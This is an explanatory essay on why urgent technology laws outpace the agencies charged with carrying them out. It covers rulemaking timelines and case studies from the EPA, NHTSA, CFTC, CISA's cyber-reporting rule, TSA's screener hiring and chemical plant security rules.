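# What happens when urgent technology laws arrive before an agency that can carry them out

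## What has to happen between a new law and a working regulator?

When the United States Congress regulates a technical subject such as oil tankers, medicines or aircraft, it usually writes the aims into a statute and leaves the details to a federal agency. The agency's staff turn the statute into binding rules, inspect the companies the rules cover and penalize those that break them. This work takes money, people and time, none of which the agency gets when the president signs the law.

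The difficulty is greatest after a disaster or scandal, when Congress legislates fast. A *crisis statute* is a law that Congress passes in response to a shocking event, usually within two years. For example, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. The act gave the Coast Guard one year to issue standards for devices that monitor the level and pressure in ships' tanks, according to *Agency Delay*, a 2018 Congressional Research Service report. *Agency capacity* means the staff, expertise, money, procedures and legal powers that an agency needs to carry out a law. Congress can create a duty with one vote, but the agency has to build capacity through a series of steps, several of which have known lengths.

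### Why the laws come in bursts

The standard account comes from the political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. As Signé (2026) explains in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, Kingdon saw three streams running through government more or less independently: problems that officials recognize, solutions that experts have worked out, and politics, meaning elections, lobbying and the public mood. An idea gets its chance when the three meet during a brief "policy window", which can be opened by a crisis or by determined advocates inside or around government. Between windows, policy may hardly move. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued in 1993 that a settled group of players often controls both how people define an issue and who gets a hearing on it, so little changes until outsiders break in.

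A shock does not guarantee a law. Thomas Birkland studied what he called focusing events, which he defined as sudden, fairly rare events that do harm or suggest future harm, and that policymakers and the public learn of at almost the same time. He found that these events do not automatically create an opportunity for policy change. Much depends on whether the public already cares about the subject, whether the cause is clear and whether organized groups are ready to push for change. In *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change* (2024), Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, including Birkland, add that nobody can know in advance which events will create such an opportunity.

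The window of attention that lets Congress pass a bill in a few months will probably close before the next budget round, a nomination and a year of recruiting are over. Petridou and colleagues also note that successful advocates have their solution ready before they draw attention to the problem. If nobody has worked out beforehand how to staff and fund the agency, a bill written in a hurry is unlikely to contain a good plan for doing so. *Crisis in Bureaucracy*, an article on the politics of homeland security, starts from the observation that policymakers fight over an agency's structure because structure affects its later decisions. The design that wins such a fight may not be the one that gets a regulator working soonest.

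### Money, a head and a staff

Once a law is signed, the agency that will carry it out needs money. An *authorization* permits spending up to a stated sum but provides no money. The money comes from an *appropriation*, which is usually a separate law, and the Constitution forbids drawing funds from the Treasury without one. No statute fixes how long Congress takes to pass an appropriation. The federal fiscal year starts on October 1, and when Congress misses that date, it commonly passes a stopgap law that limits agencies to the previous year's activities. A crisis statute signed in the autumn can therefore go unfunded for many months unless Congress includes an appropriation in it or passes an emergency one.

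Next, the office needs someone to run it. The president nominates the most senior officials and the Senate confirms them. This process has no set length and includes background checks, a committee hearing and a vote. Congress may let the president or a department head appoint lower-ranking officials without Senate confirmation, which is quicker but gives the new regulator less standing inside the government.

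The time needed for hiring is better known. Agencies filling ordinary civil-service posts must announce vacancies publicly and apply government-wide eligibility requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service*. The average hire took 101 days in fiscal year 2024, according to government personnel data reported by MeriTalk, and the administration's 2025 hiring plan aims for fewer than 80. That average comes largely from agencies that already have a personnel office and know what jobs they want to fill. A new agency looking for scarce specialists will probably take longer. Staff who will handle classified material also need a security clearance.

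### Writing the rule

Most binding federal rules go through *notice-and-comment rulemaking*, the procedure set by the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments, answers them and publishes a final rule. Presidents and later Congresses have added more steps.

Drafting comes first, and is often the longest part. *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), a study by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes economists, lawyers and subject experts working on a draft together. They may have to estimate the rule's costs and benefits, its effect on small businesses and the paperwork it will cause. GAO timed 16 rules that four agencies had finished between January 2006 and May 2008, and found that 11 took longer to reach a proposal than to go from proposal to final rule. The agency therefore spends much of the time on its own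 analysis, before the public has a text to comment on, and needs expert staff from the start.

If the rule is significant, the draft then goes to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a unit of the White House budget office, which generally has 90 days to review it. Reviews averaged 73 days in 2022, 74 in 2023, 81 in 2024 and 78 in 2025, according to government data in *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews, 2026). Reviews led to changes in 10 of the 12 rules in GAO's sample that went through the process. Independent regulatory agencies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), were exempt until an executive order in February 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). Officials have since promised to finish reviews in 28 days or less, but the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* reports that this applies to deregulatory actions, so a new safety rule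 would not qualify.

Public comment follows, and the 1946 act sets no minimum number of days for it. A 2011 executive order generally asks for at least 60 days, though agencies can allow fewer (Federal Register, 2011). The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) found that comment periods at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission now average 30 days, after White House reviews that average 70. After comments close, an agency answers them, revises the text and, if the rule is significant, sends it back to the White House for a second review. The one firm legal minimum comes after publication, when a new rule ordinarily cannot take effect for 30 days, or 60 if it is major.

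Estimates of how long the whole process takes vary, partly because they measure from different starting points. The Congressional Research Service gives an average of one to two years. The advocacy group Public Citizen, cited in Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016), counted about two and a half years for a rule with large economic effects, starting from its first listing in the government's regulatory agenda. Rules took more than four years when the agency first published an advance notice, though agencies may use such notices for harder rules. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* gives a median of 13 months, lowered by a few "instantaneous" rulemakings, and an average of a decade for four workplace-safety rules.

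The 16 rules GAO studied took an average of just over four years from the day work began. Rules at the SEC averaged a little over one year, at the Department of Transportation a little over three, and at the Food and Drug Administration seven. GAO warned that the sample does not represent all agencies. The SEC's speed may also be a poor guide now, because none of its rules in the sample went through White House review.

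An agency's main shortcut when it is short of time is to issue an *interim final rule*, which takes effect before the agency has taken public comments. It can do this if it has "good cause" to skip the proposal or if Congress has exempted the rule. A statutory deadline is not good cause by itself, but courts have allowed the shortcut where the deadline was very tight and the law particularly complicated, according to the Congressional Research Service. GAO has pointed out that an agency that skips the proposal also skips several of the analyses that accompany one. Comments are also one of the easiest ways for an agency with few staff to learn what it has got wrong, and with an interim final rule it learns this only after companies have begun to comply.

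The regulator still has work to do after it publishes a rule. Companies want guidance, meaning documents that explain how the agency interprets the rule. Inspectors have to learn the rule and need a legal right to enter premises or demand records. Enforcement requires an investigation and usually a hearing. The law sets no general time limit for these steps. Meanwhile, companies may challenge the rule in court, where a judge can suspend it or send it back to the agency. People harmed by delay can also sue, and a court may then order the agency to issue a rule that the law requires, though it cannot dictate the content.

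### One rule against a 180-day deadline

Suppose that Congress orders a single technical rule within 180 days of signature. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026 on the most capable AI models, would set that deadline for three rulemakings at once and give them to an office that does not yet exist (Rep. Trahan's office, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). The table adds up the steps, first for an agency that already has money, a head and staff, then for one that Congress has just created. The estimates are on the fast side. The drafting times come from the quickest rule in GAO's sample, an SEC rule on online forums for shareholders, which took about three months to propose and five more to finish. Subtracting a 60-day comment period from those five months leaves about 90 days for answering comments and revising. The 120-day wait for money and a head is an assumption, and a low one if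 the Senate must confirm the head.

| Step | Where the length comes from | Existing agency (days) | New agency (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriation and appointment of a head | Assumption | 0 | 120 |
| Hiring the first staff | Average federal hire, MeriTalk | 0 | 101 |
| Drafting the proposal | Quickest rule timed by GAO | 90 | 90 |
| First White House review | 2025 average, Crews | 78 | 78 |
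| Public comment | 2011 executive order | 60 | 60 |
| Answering comments and revising | Quickest rule timed by GAO | 90 | 90 |
| Second White House review | 2025 average, Crews | 78 | 78 |
| **Total to publication** | | **396** | **617** |
| Wait before the rule takes effect | Legal minimum for most rules | 30 | 30 |
| **Total to taking effect** | | **426** | **647** |

On day 180, the existing agency is 12 days into its comment period. The new agency is still recruiting and has nobody to write the draft. Even if it had had its funding and a head in place on the day the law was signed, it would need 497 days to publish.

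Faster drafting would not be enough to meet the 180-day deadline, because two White House reviews and a 60-day comment period take 216 days in total. At the nuclear regulator's quicker pace, and assuming the second review takes as long as the first, these steps take 170 days, which leaves ten for all the writing. The existing agency could draft and clear an interim final rule in 168 days, within the deadline, but the new agency would need 389 days.

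Real cases can take less or more time than this. A new office can borrow staff from other agencies and start recruiting before its head arrives, and the White House can speed up a review. But a law passed in a crisis often requires several rules at once, and a small staff cannot draft them all at the same time. Rules on technical subjects are also harder to write than rules on shareholder forums. The Federal Aviation Administration's safety rule for human space flight, also in GAO's sample, took about 23 months at an agency with decades of experience writing such rules. Many statutory deadlines are 12 to 24 months. In the example above, the existing agency would miss a 12-month deadline by about a month, and the new agency would meet only a deadline close to two years.

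### The choice of cases

The cases in the following sections each involve a shock, a law passed soon after it, a technical subject, and an agency that was new or too small for the task. One case, from 1933, is economic rather than technical, but is included because it allows a clean comparison.

Selecting cases this way leaves out agencies that had ample staff and money at the moment of the shock, so the cases cannot show how often urgent laws go wrong. They are better evidence of how the trouble arises, and of what differed where an unready agency managed well. GAO picked its 16 rules at random from four established agencies, without selecting for crises, and none was finished within 180 days. A late rule after a disaster is therefore weak evidence that the haste of the law caused the delay.

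## How late do the rules come, and why?

Between 1995 and 2014, federal agencies missed slightly more than half of their *statutory deadlines*, the dates by which a law requires an agency to issue a rule or take another action. That count includes ordinary laws as well as those passed after disasters, so a rule that arrives a year late after an oil spill may be no later than most. Estimates of how often agencies meet their deadlines range from about one in six to about one in two, mostly because researchers counted different things.

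### Counting the missed dates

The widest count comes from Atherley's *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines*, an August 2015 paper from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favors free markets and limited government. Atherley used the Unified Agenda, a list of planned rules that the government publishes twice a year, to collect about 4,320 statutory deadlines from 1995 to 2014. Agencies had met 47.4 percent of the 2,684 deadlines with enough information to judge. The true figure is probably lower because agencies report their own due dates. Atherley also counted interim final rules as finished and gave agencies the benefit of the doubt when an entry lacked an exact day.

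The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a libertarian group that has long opposed much environmental regulation, found a far worse record at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Its paper *The EPA's Dereliction of Duty* reviewed more than 1,000 Clean Air Act deadlines covering fixed sources of pollution such as power plants and factories. The EPA had missed 84 percent of the deadlines, by an average of 4.3 years. Standards for whole industries came 7.8 years late on average.

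In Atherley's data, by contrast, the EPA met 64.5 percent of its deadlines, the best rate among the ten agencies with the most deadlines. Both figures may be accurate. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review its main standards every five or eight years, and a review it never starts may never appear in the Unified Agenda. In 2005 the GAO found that the EPA had missed 256 of 338 Clean Air Act deadlines, or 76 percent (cited in Wu 2025, *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation*). That is close to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's figure, so the institute's dislike of the agency does not seem to have biased its count much. Its claim that the EPA alone, and not Congress, is to blame is harder to accept.

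Neither count measures whether deadlines help. *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (2008), by the legal scholars Jacob Gersen and Anne Joseph O'Connell, found that deadlines speed agencies up modestly. According to figures Wu quotes from the article, a deadline shortens a rulemaking by about 100 days on average, but agencies still finished an average of 386 days late, and 508 days late for significant rules.

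Besides setting deadlines, Congress can press an agency by ordering it to write a rule. Between 1950 and 1987 Congress passed 348 laws that gave the Interior Department new power to make rules, of which 69 ordered a rule and 279 only allowed one. The department published a draft within a year for about half of the orders and within four years for about 60 percent. For the optional powers, it did so for under 20 percent within a year and about 25 percent within four. An order clearly helps, but about 40 percent of the orders had not led even to a draft after four years. These numbers cover one department and stop in 1990, so they are a weak guide to how fast agencies move now.

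### The backlog at the car safety agency

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which grew out of two 1966 laws, is an established agency with a long list of overdue work. GAO's *Traffic Safety* (2022) looked at 22 rules that Congress had ordered NHTSA to write in transportation laws passed in 2012 and 2015. NHTSA had finished six by April 2022. All six were late, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026).

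NHTSA's own figures look better. Its *Rulemaking Status Report* (2024) lists 38 of 57 orders as complete: 17 of 21 from the 2012 law, 17 of 25 from the 2015 law and 4 of 11 from a 2021 law. Part of the difference is that GAO left out minor rules. NHTSA also counted an order about seatback strength as complete, though it had published only an advance notice asking for comments. That is defensible, because Congress had asked for the notice first and for a rule only if NHTSA thought one appropriate, but the notice doesn't require carmakers to change anything.

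The report is most useful for NHTSA's explanations of why each rule was late. Often the agency was still doing research, or other required rules had taken longer than it expected. Sometimes Congress had made the task awkward. The 2015 law calls for a tire-pressure warning system that nobody can reset in a way that stops it detecting a badly underinflated tire, but that owners can still reset after rotating or replacing their tires. Nine years later, NHTSA was still working out how to do both.

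Another order concerns cars with keyless ignition, which can keep idling in a garage and fill a house with carbon monoxide. NHTSA first proposed a rule in 2011, and in 2021 Congress ordered it to issue one within two years. At the end of 2024 NHTSA was still researching how long a car could safely idle and planned a new proposal for the summer of 2025. Senator Markey's office (2025) later complained that the proposal had not appeared.

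### Dodd-Frank and a small regulator's new market

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, after the 2008 financial crisis. Wu writes that it required more than 400 rules within a year, and that agencies had written 224 of them by May 2023. These are rough figures from a tracker on a House committee's website, and the 224 include rules that were not final. The 400 rules were probably not all due within a year, because Atherley's data contain only 180 deadlines of any kind for 2011. Most of those deadlines came from Dodd-Frank and the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law of the same year. Agencies met fewer than 35 percent of them.

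Dodd-Frank gave one of the heaviest workloads to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a small agency that had mainly policed futures, which are standard contracts to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date. The law also put it in charge of most of the market in swaps, in which two parties agree to exchange payments that depend on something like an interest rate or the price of oil. The swaps market was several times the size of the futures market and had been largely outside federal regulation. The CFTC had a staff of several hundred and 360 days to write most of its swaps rules.

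Within four months, its commissioners were worrying publicly that they had to move too quickly, according to a press report that Wu cites. In July 2011, with most of the rules unfinished, the commission postponed parts of the law that depended on them. Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, criticized the slow pace, while Senator Tim Johnson, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, thought it more important to get the rules right.

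The CFTC's rule on position limits took longest. These limits cap how much of the market in a commodity one trader may hold, to make it harder to corner supplies. Congress wanted them within 180 days for energy and metals and 270 days for farm products. The commission adopted a rule in October 2011, already late, and a federal judge in Washington threw it out in September 2012, shortly before it took effect. The commission had assumed that the act ordered it to impose limits, but the judge found the wording ambiguous and told the commission to reconsider whether it first had to show that limits were necessary. It finished a replacement in October 2020, more than nine years after the original deadlines. More time in 2011 might not have prevented the mistake, which concerned the meaning of the statute, but redoing the rule added to the work of an agency that already had many others to write.

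### CIRCIA: one rule, one agency

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of March 2022, known as CIRCIA, is a cleaner test because Congress mainly wanted one rule from one agency. Congress passed it after hackers entered government and company networks through software from the firm SolarWinds, and a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the East Coast. Russia's invasion of Ukraine added to the urgency, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026).

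The act requires companies that run critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. These duties begin only when the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, finishes its rule. Before the act, CISA relied mainly on companies' voluntary cooperation, so it was learning to be a regulator while writing the rule.

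Congress gave CISA two years to publish a proposal and another 18 months to finish the rule. CISA published the proposal in April 2024, a few weeks late, which made the final rule due in October 2025. According to research Atherley cites, agencies take 500 to 600 days on average to finish a rule after proposing it, and 18 months is about 550 days. Congress therefore gave CISA about the average time to finish a harder than average rule, which covers industries from water to banking. Many commenters wanted a narrower scope, less paperwork and a better fit with reporting rules that other agencies already enforce, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*.

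CISA missed the October date. After further delays, including a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security, it expected in July 2026 to finish by September. It had also lost many of its staff during 2025. By September 2026 it was preparing to hire about 250 people to rebuild core teams, as Geller (2026) reported in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*. It is unclear how much the losses slowed the rule. They came after the proposal, but while CISA needed people to work through the comments.

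CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on October 1, 2026. The rule was still under review on November 10, and no report of its release had appeared by early December, 14 months after the deadline and more than four and a half years after the law. If the review takes the usual maximum of 90 days, it will end on December 30. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. On November 9, CISA introduced a more detailed form for reporting incidents but did not say whether companies will use it under the new rule.

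### Which explanations fit?

People who study the agencies or work in them blame late rules on too few staff, unrealistic deadlines, White House review, lawsuits or deliberate political delay.

White House review is the easiest possible cause of delay to check, because the government records how long it takes. Two reviews at the 2025 average of 78 days would take 156 days, less than half the 386 days by which agencies miss their deadlines on average. The CFTC did not have to send its rules to the White House in 2011 and missed its deadlines anyway. CIRCIA's final rule was already almost a year late when the White House received it. Publication after White House approval took just under 17 days on average in a sample studied by the Cato Institute. However, an agency may hold back a draft for months because it expects a hostile reception. The review figures would not include that delay, since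 they start when the White House receives the draft.

Lawsuits explain little of the overall rate of missed deadlines. Where possible, Atherley excluded deadlines whose entries listed a lawsuit as the cause of the delay, and agencies still missed more than half of the rest. Fear of a lawsuit may matter more, because it leads agencies to spend longer justifying their rules, but nobody has measured that extra time well.

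The evidence that Congress's deadlines are too short is stronger. Many allow less than two years, which is roughly what an agency needs to finish a rule after proposing it, so little time is left to write the proposal. Agencies met more than 70 percent of their 188 deadlines in 2000 but fewer than 35 percent of their 180 deadlines in 2011. Many of the 2011 deadlines came from two new laws and were for complicated rules that agencies had never written before. Laws passed in a crisis tend to set deadlines like these. But short deadlines cannot be the whole explanation, because the EPA also missed most of its deadlines for Clean Air Act reviews, which are due every five or eight years and so are known well in advance.

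Deliberate delay is harder to detect. If presidents were slowing rules they disliked, the share of deadlines met should move when the White House changes hands. Atherley's figures for three of the busiest departments and agencies show some sign of this:

| Years | Health and Human Services | EPA | Transportation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | 62.5% | 76.2% | 45.9% |
| 2001–2004 | 50.9% | 48.1% | 45.8% |
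| 2005–2008 | 63.5% | 64.5% | 45.7% |
| 2009–2012 | 35.8% | 40.0% | 29.0% |
| 2013–2014 | 53.6% | 28.6% | 40.0% |

The rate fell at the health department and the EPA when a new president took office, George W. Bush in 2001 and Barack Obama in 2009. New officials may have put aside their predecessors' work or needed time to settle in. The 2009 fall also coincides with the two big laws of 2010, which Obama supported, so dislike of the laws probably did not cause it. At the Transportation Department, the rate hardly changed between 1996 and 2008, under presidents of both parties.

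Other research suggests that politics affects when rules come out but doesn't stop most of them. *Setting the Regulatory Agenda* (Bertelli and Doherty, 2019) found that agencies often miss the legal deadline but issue the rule before the next major election. *A Race for the Regs*, which covers laws from 1995 to 2014, argues that deadlines should work better when one party controls both Congress and the presidency. But at the Interior Department in earlier decades, unified control made no measurable difference to how soon drafts appeared. Vacant leadership posts may also delay rules, intentionally or not. According to Claims Journal (2020), lawmakers complained that year that NHTSA had missed nearly 20 deadlines, and the agency had gone all of President Trump's term without a Senate-confirmed head.

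The remaining explanation is staff and money, for which the evidence is good but indirect. NHTSA finished 37 final rules of all kinds in the three years to December 2024 and partly credited extra money from the 2021 law. Its workforce has since fallen from a peak of 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026. At Interior, draft rules under optional powers came sooner when the department had more staff in Washington, a smaller backlog and more practice at writing rules. But GAO also found a problem that more staff alone would not fix. NHTSA set milestones for reviewing its drafts but not consistently for the earlier research and writing, which take much of the time.

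The evidence best fits the explanation that rules wait in a queue. An agency must write more rules than its specialists can handle at once, Congress sets deadlines without considering this backlog, and officials decide which rules go first. Outside pressure can move a rule up the queue. When Congress ordered a rule from Interior and showed strong interest, for instance by holding hearings before and after the law passed, the chance of a draft within a year rose by about 30 percentage points. A new agency starts with no backlog, but it also has few specialists, and a crisis statute can fill its queue on the first day.

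### What a court can do about a missed date

People harmed by a delay can sue. If Congress set no date, judges weigh how long the delay has lasted, whom it harms and what else the agency has to do, and they usually side with the agency. A missed statutory date makes the case much easier to win. Appeals courts covering parts of the western United States have held that a judge must order the agency to act when it misses such a date. Wu calls that rule an outlier. Elsewhere, judges often set a new date, and they can allow more time when an agency acting in good faith could not have met the old one. Judges can hold officials in contempt for defying an order, but rarely do.

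However, somebody has to bring the case. Atherley points out that a missed deadline sometimes harms only Congress, which in practice cannot sue.

Court-ordered deadlines do seem to work. In Atherley's data, agencies met nearly 80 percent of just under 600 such deadlines. One example is the rule on hexavalent chromium, a compound used in dyes and anti-rust coatings that is dangerous to inhale. A union and the advocacy group Public Citizen asked the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace-safety agency, for a limit in 1993. The agency began work but made little progress. A lawsuit filed in 1997 failed, but a second in 2002 succeeded, and the two sides agreed on a timetable with a proposal due by October 2004 and a final rule by late February 2006. The agency met both dates.

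The comparison with Congress's dates is a little unfair. Agencies often help choose the court's dates, as in the chromium case, and may have begun the work in the years before. More than 500 of the court-ordered dates also applied to two agencies, the EPA and the Interior Department, which have long experience of such suits. The rate at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration was only 46 percent.

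A court order also changes who decides what the agency works on. The conservation group WildEarth Guardians sued the Fish and Wildlife Service so often over endangered species that the service settled and agreed on a work plan with the group. Atherley thinks the deadlines worked as intended, because Congress had in effect handed enforcement to an outside group. The Competitive Enterprise Institute objects that such settlements let environmental activists set agency policy. Both describe outsiders influencing the agency's priorities, which is a problem for a small agency. If three specialists have to work on the rule someone sued over, they cannot work on another that may matter more.

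### What a hard deadline costs

Congress can also write a penalty for lateness into the law itself, called a *hammer provision*, which takes effect without anyone having to sue. In 1984 it provided that certain ways of disposing of hazardous waste would become illegal if the EPA did not write rules on them in time. The Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 gave the Food and Drug Administration 24 months to finish its food-label rules, after which the proposed version would become binding. Congress has also withheld money from offices in the Transportation Department until they issued a rule.

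Agencies give up more to meet stricter deadlines. Gersen and O'Connell found that agencies working to a deadline use interim final rules more often, so the public comments after the rule has taken effect. Other studies that Atherley reviews link deadlines to weaker cost-benefit analysis and a greater risk of errors in carrying out the rule. Judges seldom make allowances for the rush. Wu found 103 federal appeals decisions that mentioned both a statutory deadline and the usual test of whether a rule is reasonable, and only two suggested that the court might review a rule more leniently because the agency had hurried.

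Wu proposes rewarding speed instead of punishing delay. Congress would promise lighter court review to an agency that finishes on time, so that it could issue a good enough rule without defending every choice at length. Wu thinks this suits agencies that are short of staff but share Congress's aims. Wu acknowledges that an agency may choose badly when it knows that no judge will look closely. That risk seems greatest at a new agency writing its first rules.

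A hammer like the one for food labels would also be a poor fit for such an agency, because it works only if the agency has already published a proposal that can become law. By the estimates in the previous section, a new agency would need well over a year after the law is signed just to finish its first comment period.

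## Can an agency hire the people it needs after the law has passed?

When a shortage of specialists delays an agency's rules, how well hiring works as a remedy depends on whom the agency needs. Some laws call for thousands of people to do a task that an employer can teach in a few weeks. The difficulty is then scale, because the agency must advertise jobs and test, vet and train recruits on a schedule it has never tried before. Other laws call for a few dozen people who can judge, say, whether an air bag should have opened in a particular crash. Such people are scarce, and an office with no experts of its own may not recognize a good candidate.

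Between 2000 and 2006 Congress passed three safety laws that tested agencies in both ways. GAO and the departments' inspectors general, independent auditors inside the government, later examined the results in detail.

### 56,000 airport screeners in a year

Before September 11, 2001, airlines paid private companies to screen passengers. The Aviation and Transportation Security Act, signed on November 19, 2001, created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which started with 12 employees. The agency had one year to replace the private passenger screeners with federal employees and until the end of 2002 to do the same for baggage. The act required 40 hours of instruction and 60 hours of on-the-job training, so newcomers could learn the work quickly.

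The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) met both deadlines. By December 31, 2002, it had hired 56,267 screeners for about 433 airports, according to *Review of the Transportation Security Administration's Management Controls* (2005), a report by the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Homeland Security, which absorbed TSA in 2003.

TSA hired its screeners mainly through a contractor. It invited bids in January 2002, before it knew how many screeners it needed, and told bidders to assume between 28,000 and more than 50,000. In February it chose NCS Pearson, a testing company, which offered to hire 30,000 through its existing test centers for $104 million. Because TSA could not define the contractor's work, it agreed to pay for hours worked instead of a fixed price.

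Within a month TSA changed the plan. It wanted applicants to take all their tests in one day, within two hours' drive of their local airport, so Pearson had to set up about 150 temporary centers. TSA did not estimate the cost. It also didn't give Pearson a schedule of airports until mid-June, which left about 13 weeks to find 129,000 qualified people, including a reserve for later vacancies.

| | Pearson's bid | Outcome |
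|---|---|---|
| Applicants assessed | 35,000 | 328,000 |
| Applicants qualified | 30,000 | 129,000 |
| Screeners hired | 30,000 | 56,267 |
| Cost of the contract | $104 million | $741 million |
| Cost per applicant assessed | $2,970 | $2,260 |
| Cost per screener hired | $3,470 | $13,170 |

Most of the overrun came from the number of people Pearson had to assess. TSA wanted nearly twice as many screeners as Pearson had bid for, plus the reserve, and far more applicants failed than Pearson had expected. The cost per applicant assessed, calculated from the inspector general's totals, was lower than in the bid. The press focused on the hotels. Pearson billed about $1.7 million for a resort in Telluride, Colorado, where it hired 51 screeners for five small airports. The lower cost per applicant doesn't show that the hotel spending was reasonable, because testing nine times as many people should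 have reduced that cost much further. The inspector general could not estimate what the original plan would have cost.

TSA also had almost nobody to supervise the spending. When it signed the contract, its only contracting officer was responsible for many of its other large contracts. Over the summer, program managers told Pearson to keep working without approved funding and to do whatever the deadline required. TSA did not formally change the contract until September. Pearson eventually billed $885 million, and government auditors found poor documentation for $298 million of its expenses. The two sides settled for $741 million.

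Vetting also fell behind. *A Review of Background Checks for Federal Passenger and Baggage Screeners* (DHS Office of Inspector General, 2004) reports that in autumn 2002 TSA was hiring about 5,000 screeners a week, from some 1.7 million applications. Several contractors shared the work of running up to four checks on each screener. More than 500 boxes of paperwork sat unprocessed for months. Some screeners started work before anyone had checked their criminal records, and TSA kept others on for weeks or months after a check had turned up a problem. At the end of May 2003, more than half the workforce still had at least one check outstanding.

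Some of that backlog was normal, because under the government's own timetable a screener hired in December would not have been cleared until late June. Representative John Mica said that May that about 22,000 of the 55,000 screeners had not had criminal background checks, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Thousands of U.S. airport screeners hired without background checks*. His figure probably mixed two kinds of check, because TSA's count at the end of the month showed only about 1,000 unfinished fingerprint checks but some 28,000 unfinished searches of a wider set of records. Still, the inspector general told the Associated Press, in *Official cites lax security in hiring of screeners*, that more than 18,000 screeners had worked for at least five months without all the checks the law required. TSA later fired 85 who turned out to be convicted felons. It had nearly cleared the backlog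 by October 2003, after a House subcommittee set a deadline and TSA added staff to the office in charge.

Rapid hiring put a federal workforce in place by the date Congress had chosen, but it is less clear whether it improved screening. GAO told Congress in 2004 that covert tests and other reviews had found continuing weaknesses. Roth (2016), then the department's inspector general, called the results of covert tests in 2015 "troubling and disappointing". The 2015 tests are weak evidence about the 2002 recruitment because they also covered scanning software and took place 13 years after the first hires.

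The deadline does not fully explain the poor planning either. In 2016, without that pressure, TSA gave the consulting firm Accenture a five-year, $290 million contract for recruitment and hiring. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2021) found that TSA had again failed to plan its requirements properly before signing.

### A quick rule for chemical plants and nobody to apply it

Chemical plant security required far fewer people than airport security, but they had to know much more. In October 2006 Congress ordered DHS to regulate plants whose chemicals terrorists might release or steal, and gave it six months to issue an interim final rule. DHS published the rule, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), in April 2007. The law came five years after the attacks that prompted it, so it is less clearly a crisis statute than the airport law. But the Congressional Research Service's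 *Implementation of Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS)* explains that Congress wrote it as one section of a spending bill and left most of the design to the department.

A plant that holds more than a set amount of any of 322 chemicals must report this to DHS. If DHS judges the plant high-risk, it assigns the plant to one of four tiers, and the plant writes a security plan. DHS reviews the plan, visits the plant, and approves the plan or sends it back. Inspectors later return to check whether the plant is following it. The rule sets 18 standards, covering areas such as access control and cybersecurity, and lets each plant decide how to meet them. That freedom suits companies, but DHS staff must then judge whether a plant's mix of fences, guards and software is good enough, which takes more skill than checking items off a list.

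For years DHS could not hire the people it needed. In November 2011 the new director of the office that ran the program described its problems in an internal memo, which soon leaked. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Caldwell 2012), GAO testimony to Congress, summarizes the memo. More than five years after the law passed, the office had not approved any security plans or carried out any compliance inspections. The director wrote that the office had planned poorly, hired people before working out what it needed them to do, lacked staff with the right skills, and relied too heavily on contractors. The memo was one manager's view, and another DHS official thought it too negative.

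DHS had spent about $442 million on the program by 2012 and had permission for 242 full-time positions, according to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2013), so money was not the obvious constraint. The first reviewers had no guidance on how to judge a plan, so they applied the 18 standards as a checklist, contrary to Congress's intent. The office then tried passing each plan from one specialist to the next, and thousands of plans ended up waiting for a single quality reviewer.

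In July 2012 the office began sending plans to teams whose members worked on them at the same time. Contractors did the technical review, and government staff decided whether to approve the plans. If a plan had gaps, an inspector visited the plant to help fix them. Previously, the office had finished the whole review before sending a plan back. By the end of the year it had approved 18 plans, all with conditions, and officials expected to reach 30 to 40 a month. About 3,120 plans were waiting, and GAO calculated that reviewing them would take another seven to nine years. Its estimate left out about 900 plants that DHS had not yet placed in a final tier.

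Between February 2014 and February 2015, DHS approved an average of 85 plans a month, more than twice the rate GAO had assumed in its forecast. By the end of that period it had approved 1,526 plans, covering about 43 percent of the plants it regulated. At that pace the rest would have taken about two more years, though DHS still had to assign final tiers to some plants and would soon need to start reinspecting others. DHS credited its new process and growing experience for the faster pace, but it had kept no data on the old process, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The number of plants DHS regulated had also fallen, from about 4,500 in early 2012 to about 3,600 three years later.

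Approving plans also did nothing about facilities that never reported to DHS. In April 2013 an explosion killed 15 people at a fertilizer business in West, Texas, that had not told DHS about its ammonium nitrate, one of the listed chemicals. Federal agencies then began sharing information to find other facilities that belonged in the program, according to GAO's 2014 testimony *Critical Infrastructure Protection*. In 2014 Congress also gave the program a firmer legal basis, though again with an expiry date.

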